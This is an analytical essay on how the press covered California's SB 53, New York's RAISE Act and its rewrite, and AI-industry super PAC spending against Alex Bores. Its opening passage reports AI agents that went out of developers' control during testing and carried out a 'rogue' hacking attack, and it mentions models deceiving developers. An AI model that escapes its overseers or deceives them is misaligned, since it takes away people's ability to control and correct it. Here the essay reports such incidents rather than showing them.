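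The narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which Winshell had criticized in 2025, may be another reason. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and no account of the Hugging Face attack describes any injuries. The attack might still qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer, but the state would have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. Without injuries, many of these may not have been reportable under SB 53.

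The news stories did not explain any of this. SB 53 does not appear in Xinhua's story, AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), or *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) from the security site CyberScoop. The omission was defensible, since the state had not made the law central to its case. But reporters had called SB 53 a landmark a year earlier, and someone should have asked Bonta why he was relying on older laws.

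Reporters disagreed more with Bonta over the word "rogue". In the complaint, he objects that press reports and OpenAI's statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was foreseeable. CalMatters still used the word in its headline, in quotation marks, and Engadget used it without them in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The word makes the attack sound like an accident that nobody expected, while Bonta was accusing OpenAI of testing dangerous models carelessly. Johnson quoted the objection in full, and Boone gave the most space to OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found.

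### How many outlets followed

At least 18 outlets covered the signing of SB 53, and at least eight covered the lawsuit. Those eight include the five already mentioned, as well as ABC News, in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (ABC News, 2026); NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026); and the local site SFist, in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Far fewer outlets covered the events that actually tested the law.

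| Story | Outlets, at least | Place of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, September 2025 | 18 | Main subject |
| Limits on whistleblower protection, December 2025 | 2 | Main subject |
| GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, February 2026 | 1 | The law OpenAI allegedly broke |
| Newsom's order, September 2026 | 3, plus a reprint | Headlines focus on the "kill switch" or the vetoed bill |
| Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | 8 | Absent from the AP, CalMatters, CyberScoop and Xinhua stories |

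These are minimum counts, and reprints of AP's story would raise the total for the lawsuit. Still, the gap between 18 outlets and one or two is too wide for undercounting alone to explain. The signing came with a date, a press release and politicians to quote. To report the Codex complaint, a journalist had to compare a company's safety framework with a model's safety report and then explain a dispute over three words.

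## The RAISE Act from passage to Hochul's rewrite and signature

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California legislators passed SB 53, but Governor Hochul did not sign it until December 19. During those six months, reporters covered a lobbying campaign, a rewrite that Hochul's office would not discuss in detail, and a last-minute deal whose wording the public had not seen. By the end of the year, news outlets were using the same name for different versions of the law, and a few stories mixed the versions together.

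### Passage and the first objections

When the bill passed, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the first stories gave the proposed ban nearly as much weight as the bill. The headline of WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) continues, "The feds may block their rules". Andrews' article for the privacy association IAPP, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, mentions Congress first and then calls the bill "potential landmark legislation".

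Both stories were clearer about who opposed the bill than most reporting on SB 53 would be. WXXI reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, opposed it, and let the group's president, Julie Samuels, explain why. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions, rather than for models in general. Andrews quoted the AI Alliance and named IBM, Meta and Oracle among its members. The alliance argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of a model, and that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York. Andrews's list of members was useful because the alliance's letter to legislators presented it as speaking for "the open source AI community" (AI Alliance, 2025).

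WXXI News also reported that a third party would review developers' safety plans, but the bill no longer required this. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Gounardes, had introduced it with a memo listing four things AI labs should do. Two of them, the third-party review and protection for whistleblowers, were removed before the bill passed. WXXI's mistake may have come from relying on the memo.

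The angriest quotes date from before the vote. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend "north of six figures" against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills. Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he would not take tech advice from a company that had hired Daniel Penny, a man acquitted over a death on the New York subway. Gounardes, the other sponsor, said the loudest voices in tech were "the same people who bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign". Six months later, Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

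Neither remark answered the network's memo, which listed worst cases such as students facing rules meant for companies the size of OpenAI. The RAISE Act's $100 million spending threshold would have excluded students. But the network was attacking three bills in the memo, and some of its examples may have concerned the other two. City & State repeated the examples without saying which bill each one concerned.

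### Following the money

Opponents of SB 53 had mostly made their case in private, but in New York reporters could trace some of the spending through lobbying disclosures and public records of online ads. Transformer's October article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* made the best use of these records, finding that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing online petitions.

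The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads since the start of June. Nearly $60,000 of that went to Google ads against the RAISE Act, and those ads appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave people a form letter to send to Hochul. Transformer reported a total of "at least $300,000" and described it as money spent against AI regulation in New York, since the contracts and some of the ads also concerned other bills.

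Transformer was less careful about the bill's support, reporting that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill but not naming the pollster. It also pointed readers to an op-ed Bores had written for the newsletter, which at least showed its connection to him. Its forecast was good. Insiders told Transformer that a veto was unlikely but that Hochul might weaken the bill. The newsletter singled out the spending threshold and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models as vulnerable, and Hochul's rewrite removed both.

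Bloomberg's services covered the lobbying from the summer until December. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the California investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto. In November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. On December 3, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

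The December report is the most informative of the three about developers, because it names two companies that the law would regulate, Alphabet and Meta. But their spending shows only that they cared about the bill. They could have been asking for a veto, amendments or a copy of California's law. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, was soon publicly requesting a copy of California's law. The headlines also differ on who was behind the campaign, with venture capitalists blamed in August and "Big Tech" in December. Yet the investors' network claimed to speak for "Little Tech" and had warned that the bills would help big companies.

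In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Hayden Field of The Verge (2025) used Meta's public ad records to show that the AI Alliance had run a smaller campaign against the bill. The alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads, starting on November 23, and may have reached more than two million people. Its members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon, and the rest of the headline calls universities "part of the push against" the bill.

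The article's text is milder than its headline. Field asked the universities whether they knew they had been "inadvertently" part of an ad campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment in time. The evidence shows that the universities belonged to the alliance, but not that any of them chose to fight the bill or approved the ads. Field was still right to report their membership, because an ad from a group of universities and companies may seem more trustworthy than one from companies alone. The sum was less than a tenth of what Transformer had traced to the American Innovators Network.

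### The parents' letter

On December 12, more than 150 parents sent Hochul a letter urging her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, organized the letter, which cited reporting by CNBC and Transformer as evidence of industry pressure. Field covered the letter the same day in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Three days later, the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) quoted the opening of Field's story to publicize the campaign.

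The letter, as published by Tech Oversight Project (2025), wrongly claims that a company would have to hold back a model found to encourage self-harm in minors. The June bill's release ban applied only to critical harm, which required at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

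Field quoted the parents who had "lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media" and gave most of the legal definition in the next paragraph, but did not point out that the definition had little to do with those harms. *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill*, from the public radio station WRVO, similarly quotes Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam. Her experience explains why she distrusts technology companies, but the RAISE Act was not written to stop scams of that kind. Readers of either story could have thought that Hochul was weakening a child safety law.

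### The rewrite

The bill reached Hochul on Tuesday, December 9, according to Open States, a public database of legislation. That day she sent legislators a redline, a marked-up text that New York governors use to propose changes to a bill after it passes. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer with *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act …*. Two people who had read the redline said that Hochul had replaced the entire bill with SB 53's text, almost word for word.

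Lapowsky compared the two texts in detail and found that the rewrite dropped the release ban, the spending threshold and the clause on distilled models. Lapowsky also noticed the less visible change to incident reports, which companies would now have to file only after harm had occurred. One source complained that dropping the distillation clause "let China off the hook", because legislators had written it with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind.

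Another objection was that copying California would achieve very little, because SB 53 already required large developers to publish their safety plans. An identical law would mainly add a second attorney general who could punish them. A source saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". Someone who wanted uniform rules would consider the overlap an advantage.

Both of Lapowsky's sources disliked the rewrite, and Lapowsky quoted nobody who defended it. Readers could not tell whether the sources worked for the sponsors, who had good reason to make Hochul's opening offer look extreme. But other reporters confirmed the central claim with their own sources, and the text that legislators eventually enacted follows SB 53 closely.

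Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* credited Transformer and added an error. It listed "a requirement to report security incidents" among the provisions Hochul had removed. A few lines earlier, it had said that the California law she was copying requires companies to report safety incidents. The redline gave companies 15 days to report them, according to David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. Axios' source may have been referring to incidents that had not yet hurt anyone.

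Reporters also disagreed about how long Hochul had to decide. WRVO reported a deadline of Friday, December 19, and Lapowsky reported December 20. Dayen wrote that negotiations would end on December 19 but that she could sign or veto the bill until December 31. Axios explained that a governor has ten days after receiving a bill, not counting Sundays. Counting from December 9, that rule gives December 20, the date Lapowsky reported.

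The bill had only just formally reached Hochul, although Dayen wrote that it had been "sitting on Hochul's desk for months" and WRVO also described it as being on her desk. Hochul could still have been responsible for the delay, because New York governors can choose when to call for a bill, as Andrews had explained in June.

### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

Hochul did not explain her proposed rewrite in detail while she was negotiating, so reporters had to look elsewhere for her motive. Their accounts differ most on the role of money.

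| Outlet | Main explanation | Tech fundraisers for Hochul | Fundraiser by the bill's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Lapowsky) | Fear of a super PAC, according to one source | Not mentioned | $250,000, held by Bores |
| Axios | None given; reports that companies wanted the bill to resemble SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The American Prospect (Dayen) | She sided with technology interests that had raised money for her | Ron Conway and Tech:NYC | Mentioned, without a host or an amount |
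| WRVO | Lobbying by industry, with Trump's order as a complication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fox News | Pressure from Big Tech, according to the sponsors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Dayen opens by saying that Hochul had adopted language favored by "the same Big Tech interests that have held fundraisers for her". Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, hosted those fundraisers. Much later in the article, Dayen adds that supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for her. This was probably the event at which Bores had raised $250,000. Lapowsky reported that event without mentioning the other two.

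Only Dayen reported that both sides had raised money. Coverage of just one side could mislead readers. Those who knew only about Conway and Tech:NYC could conclude that the industry had bought the rewrite, while those who knew only about Bores could conclude that donations made no difference, since he had raised a large sum and Hochul had gutted his bill anyway. No outlet gave amounts for both sides, and without a figure for the technology fundraisers, nobody could tell which side had raised more. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed her decision to collect from both, which would explain the timing but not her choice.

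Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Transformer that "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged bills on their merits. This was the only direct denial in any of the five outlets. Dayen's story relied most on the donations, but the statement Hochul's office sent him after press time was a general one about New York's "common-sense laws". Axios and Fox News printed versions of the same statement, which didn't indicate whether she would sign, change or veto the bill.

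The theory about the super PAC has weaker support. Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun running ads that week against Bores, a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores told Rolling Stone that the ad campaign was "a message to the governor", and Fox News repeated the quote. Hochul may well have noticed the ads, but Lapowsky's source was guessing, and Bores, as the target of the ads, was not a neutral judge of them.

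Fox News's story opens with Bores blaming Big Tech and reports that Hochul had "severely watered down" the bill. In it, Bores also claims that "AI oligarchs" had "already bought the White House". The American Prospect and Fox News are far apart politically, yet both tell readers that a Democratic governor gave in to technology companies. Fox News may have enjoyed a quarrel among Democrats, and its story ends with Trump's case for a single national approval process, but it does not treat the bill as a left-wing project.

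### Trump's order and Tech:NYC's argument

WRVO gave the most attention to Trump, who had signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. The station reported that Hochul "acknowledged the executive order is now part of her decision-making". The remarks it quotes are from December 8, before Trump signed the order. In them, she says that losing the power to protect New Yorkers would be "devastating" and that rules ought to come from Washington.

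She also sent the redline two days before Trump signed the order, so the order itself cannot have caused the rewrite, although Trump was already promising it and the threat may have influenced her. WRVO overstated the order's effect when it described it as "pre-empting states' ability to regulate AI". Andrews, covering Hochul's signature for IAPP, explained more exactly that the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

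WRVO and Fox News both printed the industry's best argument for the rewrite. Samuels of Tech:NYC called California's law workable and said that if New York copied it, there would be "a de facto national standard". Every major technology company operates in both states, so matching rules would spare them from preparing different documents for each state. Hochul could have found this argument persuasive regardless of anyone's donations. Dayen answered it indirectly by arguing that industry could now obtain both weak state rules and federal limits on strong ones.

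Neither outlet mentioned that Samuels had changed her position. In June, she had objected to regulating models in general, and SB 53 regulates them. She may have decided that California's law was tolerable once it existed, or that it was the best she could get, and reporters could have asked her about this.

Dayen's and Lapowsky's accounts also differed on whether Hochul had given Tech:NYC what it wanted. Dayen cited the group's statement to The New York Times that the bill should more closely resemble California's, and wrote that the rewrite "does exactly this". Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had requested, and that in negotiations the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Both could be true if the group supported California's overall approach but preferred a few of New York's clauses. Tech:NYC declined to comment to Transformer.

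### "Sweeping" and "watered down"

Hochul signed the bill on Friday, December 19, after a week of further negotiations. Axios' headline, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, makes the result sound like a triumph for regulation, and City & State's, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, like a partial defeat. Axios was comparing New York with most other states, which had no such rules, while City & State was comparing the deal with the bill that legislators had passed in June.

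City & State published a more informative comparison. It reported that legislators had won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and that companies would have to describe in "detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, the word in Hochul's draft. It also listed what legislators had lost, including the ban on releasing unsafe models. It was less exact about the ban's replacement, which it described as a "warning" in the company's safety plan. The agreed text calls for summaries of large developers' risk assessments, which may not contain a warning.

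Axios reported that lobbyists had secured changes to the bill. But it described reporting rules for "both big and small models", while the agreed text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text distinguishes between large and small developers, both of which must report incidents.

Two specialist outlets were more precise. The headline of MLex's *NY governor signs AI transparency law revised toward Calif. standard* states what kind of law it is, that Hochul had changed it, and in which direction. But the story's first sentence claims that the law requires large companies to "test their models", although neither California's law nor the agreed text prescribes any tests. Pluribus News' *Hochul signs AI safety bill* reports in its opening that Hochul had reached an agreement "to narrow the measure's scope".

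Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Isabelle Bousquette of The Wall Street Journal also reported the claim, attributing it to the bill's sponsor. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) disagreed, arguing in the New York Law Journal article *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the law went no further in substance than SB 53.

The agreed text partly supports Gounardes. It has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. But unlike California's law, which protects some whistleblowers, it protects none. The New York law could become considerably stricter if the office uses its powers, but a reporter could not have known in December whether it would.

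Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told The New York Times they now supported the act. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", although he still preferred a national standard. He was praising the similarity of the two laws, which Hochul's rewrite had created. Andrews's story mentions Leading the Future's campaign against the earlier bill but not that OpenAI's president was helping to pay for it, so readers could not see the tension between that funding and OpenAI's support for the act.

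Bloomberg Law's headline, *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), was accurate for the trade groups and investors that had fought the June bill. It left out that, by the evening of December 19, Tech:NYC was now satisfied with the final version and two of the leading developers were welcoming it.

### A signing as defiance

Reporters framed the signing as a conflict with Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal's summary begins "Days after President Trump moved to block states from regulating AI". eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* called it a "defiant signing", and Berman and Oberfield called it "an ostensible act of defiance". Hochul and Bores encouraged this reading. Hochul wrote on X, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", and Bores claimed to have defeated an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop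 the bill.

Hochul defied Trump by signing the act eight days after he had warned states against such laws. But she had also removed the provisions that the industry most disliked and adopted a text that companies already had to obey in California. eWeek's description of "strict new rules" hardly reflects these concessions. Axios covered both the defiance and the concessions, mentioning Trump's order near the top and the lobbyists' success further down. City & State focused mainly on the bargaining in Albany and better explained why the law looked as it did.

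Trump's order makes it hard to judge polarization from December's coverage. A story about Hochul defying Trump sounds partisan, but the legislature's treatment of the bill was much less so. Andrews reported in June that the Senate vote was nearly unanimous, and Bloomberg Law called the bill bipartisan in August. WRVO wrote that it had passed "over the objections of some Republicans", which suggests a party fight but is compatible with broad support.

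### Fines, liability and the start date

Hochul could not change the bill by signing it, so on December 19 she signed the text the legislature had passed in June, with the release ban and the high fines still in it. The changes existed only as an agreement with legislators to pass a chapter amendment in the new year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of the memorandum in which she listed the promised changes and added: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

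MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explained this procedure most clearly, in January. City & State nearly explained it on the day of the signing, when it reported that the law "will be substantially rewritten next year". Axios did not explain it. Nor did Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*, which refers to "Hochul's version" as if she had signed it. Anyone who read those last two stories over Christmas and then looked up the new statute would have found rules that the stories said had been removed.

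The fines caused the most confusion, because three sets of figures had appeared within two weeks. Hochul's redline cut the June bill's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million for any violation, and the final deal raised the cap for repeat violations to $3 million. Engadget, citing Politico, gave both the June figures and the final ones, but it misstated the reporting deadline as 72 hours from when an incident occurs. Under the agreed text, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or has learned enough to reasonably believe it, so a company that discovers an incident a month late has not yet missed its deadline.

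Field's December 23 story combined details from different stages of the bill. Field wrote that Hochul had "increased the deadline for disclosure" of incidents. The redline did so, but legislators restored the 72-hour deadline before she signed. The story also said companies would report incidents to the attorney general, as in the June text, but under the deal they would report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. It listed DeepSeek among the companies covered, which was doubtful once coverage depended on revenue and the law no longer mentioned distilled models.

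City & State and Andrews both wrongly placed the new office in a "Department of Finance". It is actually in the department that supervises banks and insurers. The mistake obscures New York's choice to put AI developers under a financial regulator that already examines companies and bills them for the cost.

Bloomberg Law made a more serious error about liability. It wrote in its second paragraph that developers "will be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events enabled by their systems". The final text, published by the New York State Senate, does not create such liability. Like SB 53, it fines large developers for breaking the act's rules, such as the duty to follow their own safety frameworks, not for the harm their models cause. Victims cannot sue under the act, but it does not affect their rights under other laws.

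The June text was somewhat closer to Bloomberg Law's description, because the state could have sued over the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, though the offense would still have been the release. WXXI described this better in June, when it reported that developers would be liable "for certain violations of the law".

Government Technology magazine correctly linked the fines to missing reports and false statements, as did Berman and Oberfield. Both accounts omitted the fine for a company that breaks its own framework, the part of the law most closely tied to how developers behave. They could hardly have done better, since legislators had not yet published the new text.

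Berman and Oberfield also told lawyers that the act would be enforceable 90 days after the signing, "this coming spring". Andrews, Bloomberg Law and CIO Dive all said it would start in January 2027. The spring date comes from the June text, which takes effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, and the January date comes from the deal. The January date was the useful one for most readers, but Berman and Oberfield had correctly read the only statute that existed, and the amendment's slow progress made their date more relevant than it seemed.

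### The amendment in 2026

Legislators introduced the amendment in early January. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and it reached Hochul on March 20. The wiki is not fully reliable, because it lists whistleblower protections that are not in the text. But Davis Wright Tremaine and other law firms confirm that Hochul signed the amendment on March 27.

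Going by the wording of the two acts, the original RAISE Act seems to have taken effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after December 19, and stayed in force for eight days, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its fines of up to $30 million. Hochul's second signature then moved the start to January 1, 2027. Those eight days probably made no practical difference, because everyone involved knew that the replacement was coming. They would still have made a good story, particularly after so many outlets had reported in December that the release ban had been dropped.

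General news outlets seem to have paid little attention to the March signing. The detailed accounts come from law firms writing for clients. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) said that Hochul had overhauled a law she had signed three months earlier, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* called the amendment the final version of the act.

This was predictable, because reporters had already presented the agreed changes as law in December, which left them no obvious news in March. But the March text was the first that anybody could check the earlier stories against, and it made errors such as Bloomberg Law's claim about liability easy to find. Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators narrowed the act, but its opening sentence still calls the act "sweeping",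 the adjective from December.

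## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

On November 17, 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future named Alex Bores as the first politician it would try to defeat. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and Governor Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary is practically certain to win the general election.

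By the primary on June 23, 2026, outside groups had spent more than $27 million attacking or supporting Bores. Many reporters described the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. That description was easy to follow, but it was misleading about where the money on both sides came from.

### The first target

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

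Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's successful strategy of using a large fund to punish a few opponents and reward friends in both parties, so that other politicians see the consequences of opposing or supporting the industry. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that crypto super PACs spent over $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised the main crypto super PAC, Fairshake.

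Bores suited this purpose well. In their statement, Vlasto and his Republican co-leader, Zac Moffatt, called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. But defeating Bores could not undo a bill the legislature had already passed. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

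CNBC and TechCrunch both reported the announcement on November 17 but identified the donors differently. CNBC's story, reprinted as Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, lists Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway and "numerous others". It does not mention Brockman or OpenAI. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025) names Brockman in its first sentence and gives his job at OpenAI.

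The summary of TechCrunch's article in Ground News' *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* was less careful, listing the backers as "Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and other tech leaders". On the same day, readers could learn that OpenAI's president was a donor, that OpenAI itself was, or nothing about OpenAI. Bellan's article was the most accurate. CNBC's omission mattered because Brockman helped run a company that the RAISE Act would regulate directly, whereas Andreessen Horowitz and Conway were investors.

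TechCrunch also gave the bill more space. Bellan covered the safety plans, the incident reports, the release ban and the $30 million maximum fine. She also included Bores's account that the sponsors had dropped outside audits because the industry refused to accept them. CNBC left out the release ban, the strictest part of the bill, and gave no figure for the penalties.

Both stories contain mistakes. CNBC placed Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, in the Assembly. It also reported that Newsom had vetoed a California AI bill "in September". The bill was SB 1047, which he vetoed in September 2024, but a reader would naturally assume September 2025, when he signed SB 53. Bellan wrote that Leading the Future planned a "multibillion-dollar effort" against Bores, but its fund of about $100 million could not pay for that.

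Neither story mentions SB 53, although it had become law seven weeks earlier and covered many of the same issues as the New York bill. The super PAC's main complaint was that New York would add to a patchwork of state rules, so readers needed to know how much the bill differed from a law the same companies already had to obey. Neither reporter asked an independent expert about this. CNBC alternated between quotes from the super PAC and Bores, while Bellan, who had heard Bores speak at a workshop for journalists that evening, gave him most of the second half of her article.

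### From the RAISE Act to Palantir

The first ad came out in late 2025 and criticized Bores for wanting to regulate AI. Later ads turned to his past work for Palantir, a data analysis company whose customers include US immigration authorities.

The Palantir attack was correct that Bores had been an engineer there. But Fortune (2026) added that he had cited ethical concerns when he left, which changes what readers can infer about him from the job. Reporters describing these ads also had good reason to mention Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, because he had given money to the super PAC that was attacking Bores for working at the company. NOTUS and Bellan both listed Lonsdale as a donor and noted his connection to Palantir, so the information was available to anyone who covered the later ads.

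Public opinion probably explains the change of subject. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. Bores had been delighted when Leading the Future promised to spend millions against him because he might regulate large technology companies. He told reporters, "I just basically forward that to my constituents." An ad linking him to Palantir was more likely to hurt him among Manhattan Democrats than one about his regulation of AI.

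The change makes the campaign harder to interpret. A voter who turned against Bores because of Palantir was not rejecting the RAISE Act, and may have favored stricter rules for technology companies. Federal election filings list an ad's cost and who made it, but not what it said. In the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a filing from June, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, describes a payment only as "television advertising" and names the candidate it opposed. The roughly $8 million that Think Big spent against Bores is therefore a poor measure of how much it spent criticizing his bill.

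Reporters continued to describe Bores mainly as the target of an attack on AI regulation. This fairly explained why Leading the Future had chosen him, but it led some reporters to describe the RAISE Act as if it had not changed since then. On June 24, almost three months after Hochul's rewrite became law, Fortune called the act "one of the more sweeping state-level AI regulation bills in the country".

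*Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, recounted a Politico investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores. Politico's evidence suggested a link to You Can Push Back, a super PAC created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The group declined to comment to Politico. Nguyen also reported that Bores and his campaign had never planned to center his candidacy on AI safety, and that the rival super PACs had labeled him an AI safety candidate.

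### Anthropic's restricted gift

The network that supported Bores is called Public First. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, it has a lead super PAC of the same name, a Democratic arm called Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm called Defending Our Values. They work alongside Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. The similar names caused confusion in news coverage. Bellan (2026) described Public First Action as a PAC in *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*, and Fortune later counted it among the super PACs.

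On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the money as going to candidates. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) similarly opened by reporting that Anthropic would spend $20 million "to back U.S. political candidates", and attributed this to the company's statement.

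Anthropic (2026) did not say that the money was for elections. It wrote that Public First Action would "support public education about AI, promote safeguards, and ensure America leads the AI race" and would work with Republicans, Democrats and independents who shared its priorities. It also complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side. A reporter could easily infer that the money was for elections, but should have presented this as an inference.

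Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* cited an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had barred its gift from being used to influence federal elections. The newsletter said that several outlets, including Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer itself, had wrongly assumed otherwise. It also reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions.

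Transformer was right to criticize Anthropic as well as the press. Anthropic knew that prominent stories were wrong and did not correct them, and the mistake made Public First look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was at the time. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said publicly that neither donation could go toward electing or defeating candidates at any level of government.

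Despite the restriction, Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action could have helped Bores indirectly, without paying for any of his ads. A nonprofit like Public First Action may not make electing candidates its main activity, which usually means it must keep political spending below half of its total spending. If the group spent Anthropic's money on public education, it could spend more of other donors' money on elections without breaking that rule. None of the stories about the restriction mentioned this.

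Many later stories still left out that Anthropic's $20 million to Public First Action was only for educating the public. On the day of the primary, Nguyen wrote that Public First Action had received $20 million from Anthropic and directly funded Jobs and Democracy PAC. Both facts are correct, but together they suggest that Anthropic's money went into the super PAC. A news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office did mention the restriction. It also pointed out that both networks supported some safety rules, so calling one "pro" and the other "anti" regulation exaggerated the difference.

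### "OpenAI" against "Anthropic"

OpenAI's name gradually became shorthand for one side of the race, although OpenAI itself is not on any of the donor lists that reporters published for Leading the Future. The Verge (2026) explained how this happened. Leading the Future no longer seemed to represent the whole industry once Meta announced its own super PACs, and several of the group's donors had invested in OpenAI. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action then made OpenAI and Anthropic an obvious pair of opponents for reporters.

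The best stories distinguished the companies from the donors in very few words. Fortune described the attackers on June 24 as "a political group financed by investors in OpenAI". NPR, in WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, wrote of "a super PAC with ties to OpenAI" and groups "linked to" Anthropic, although the sentence before referred to ad spending "by AI companies". These descriptions are short enough for a news summary, so lack of space is a weak excuse for attributing the spending to the companies themselves.

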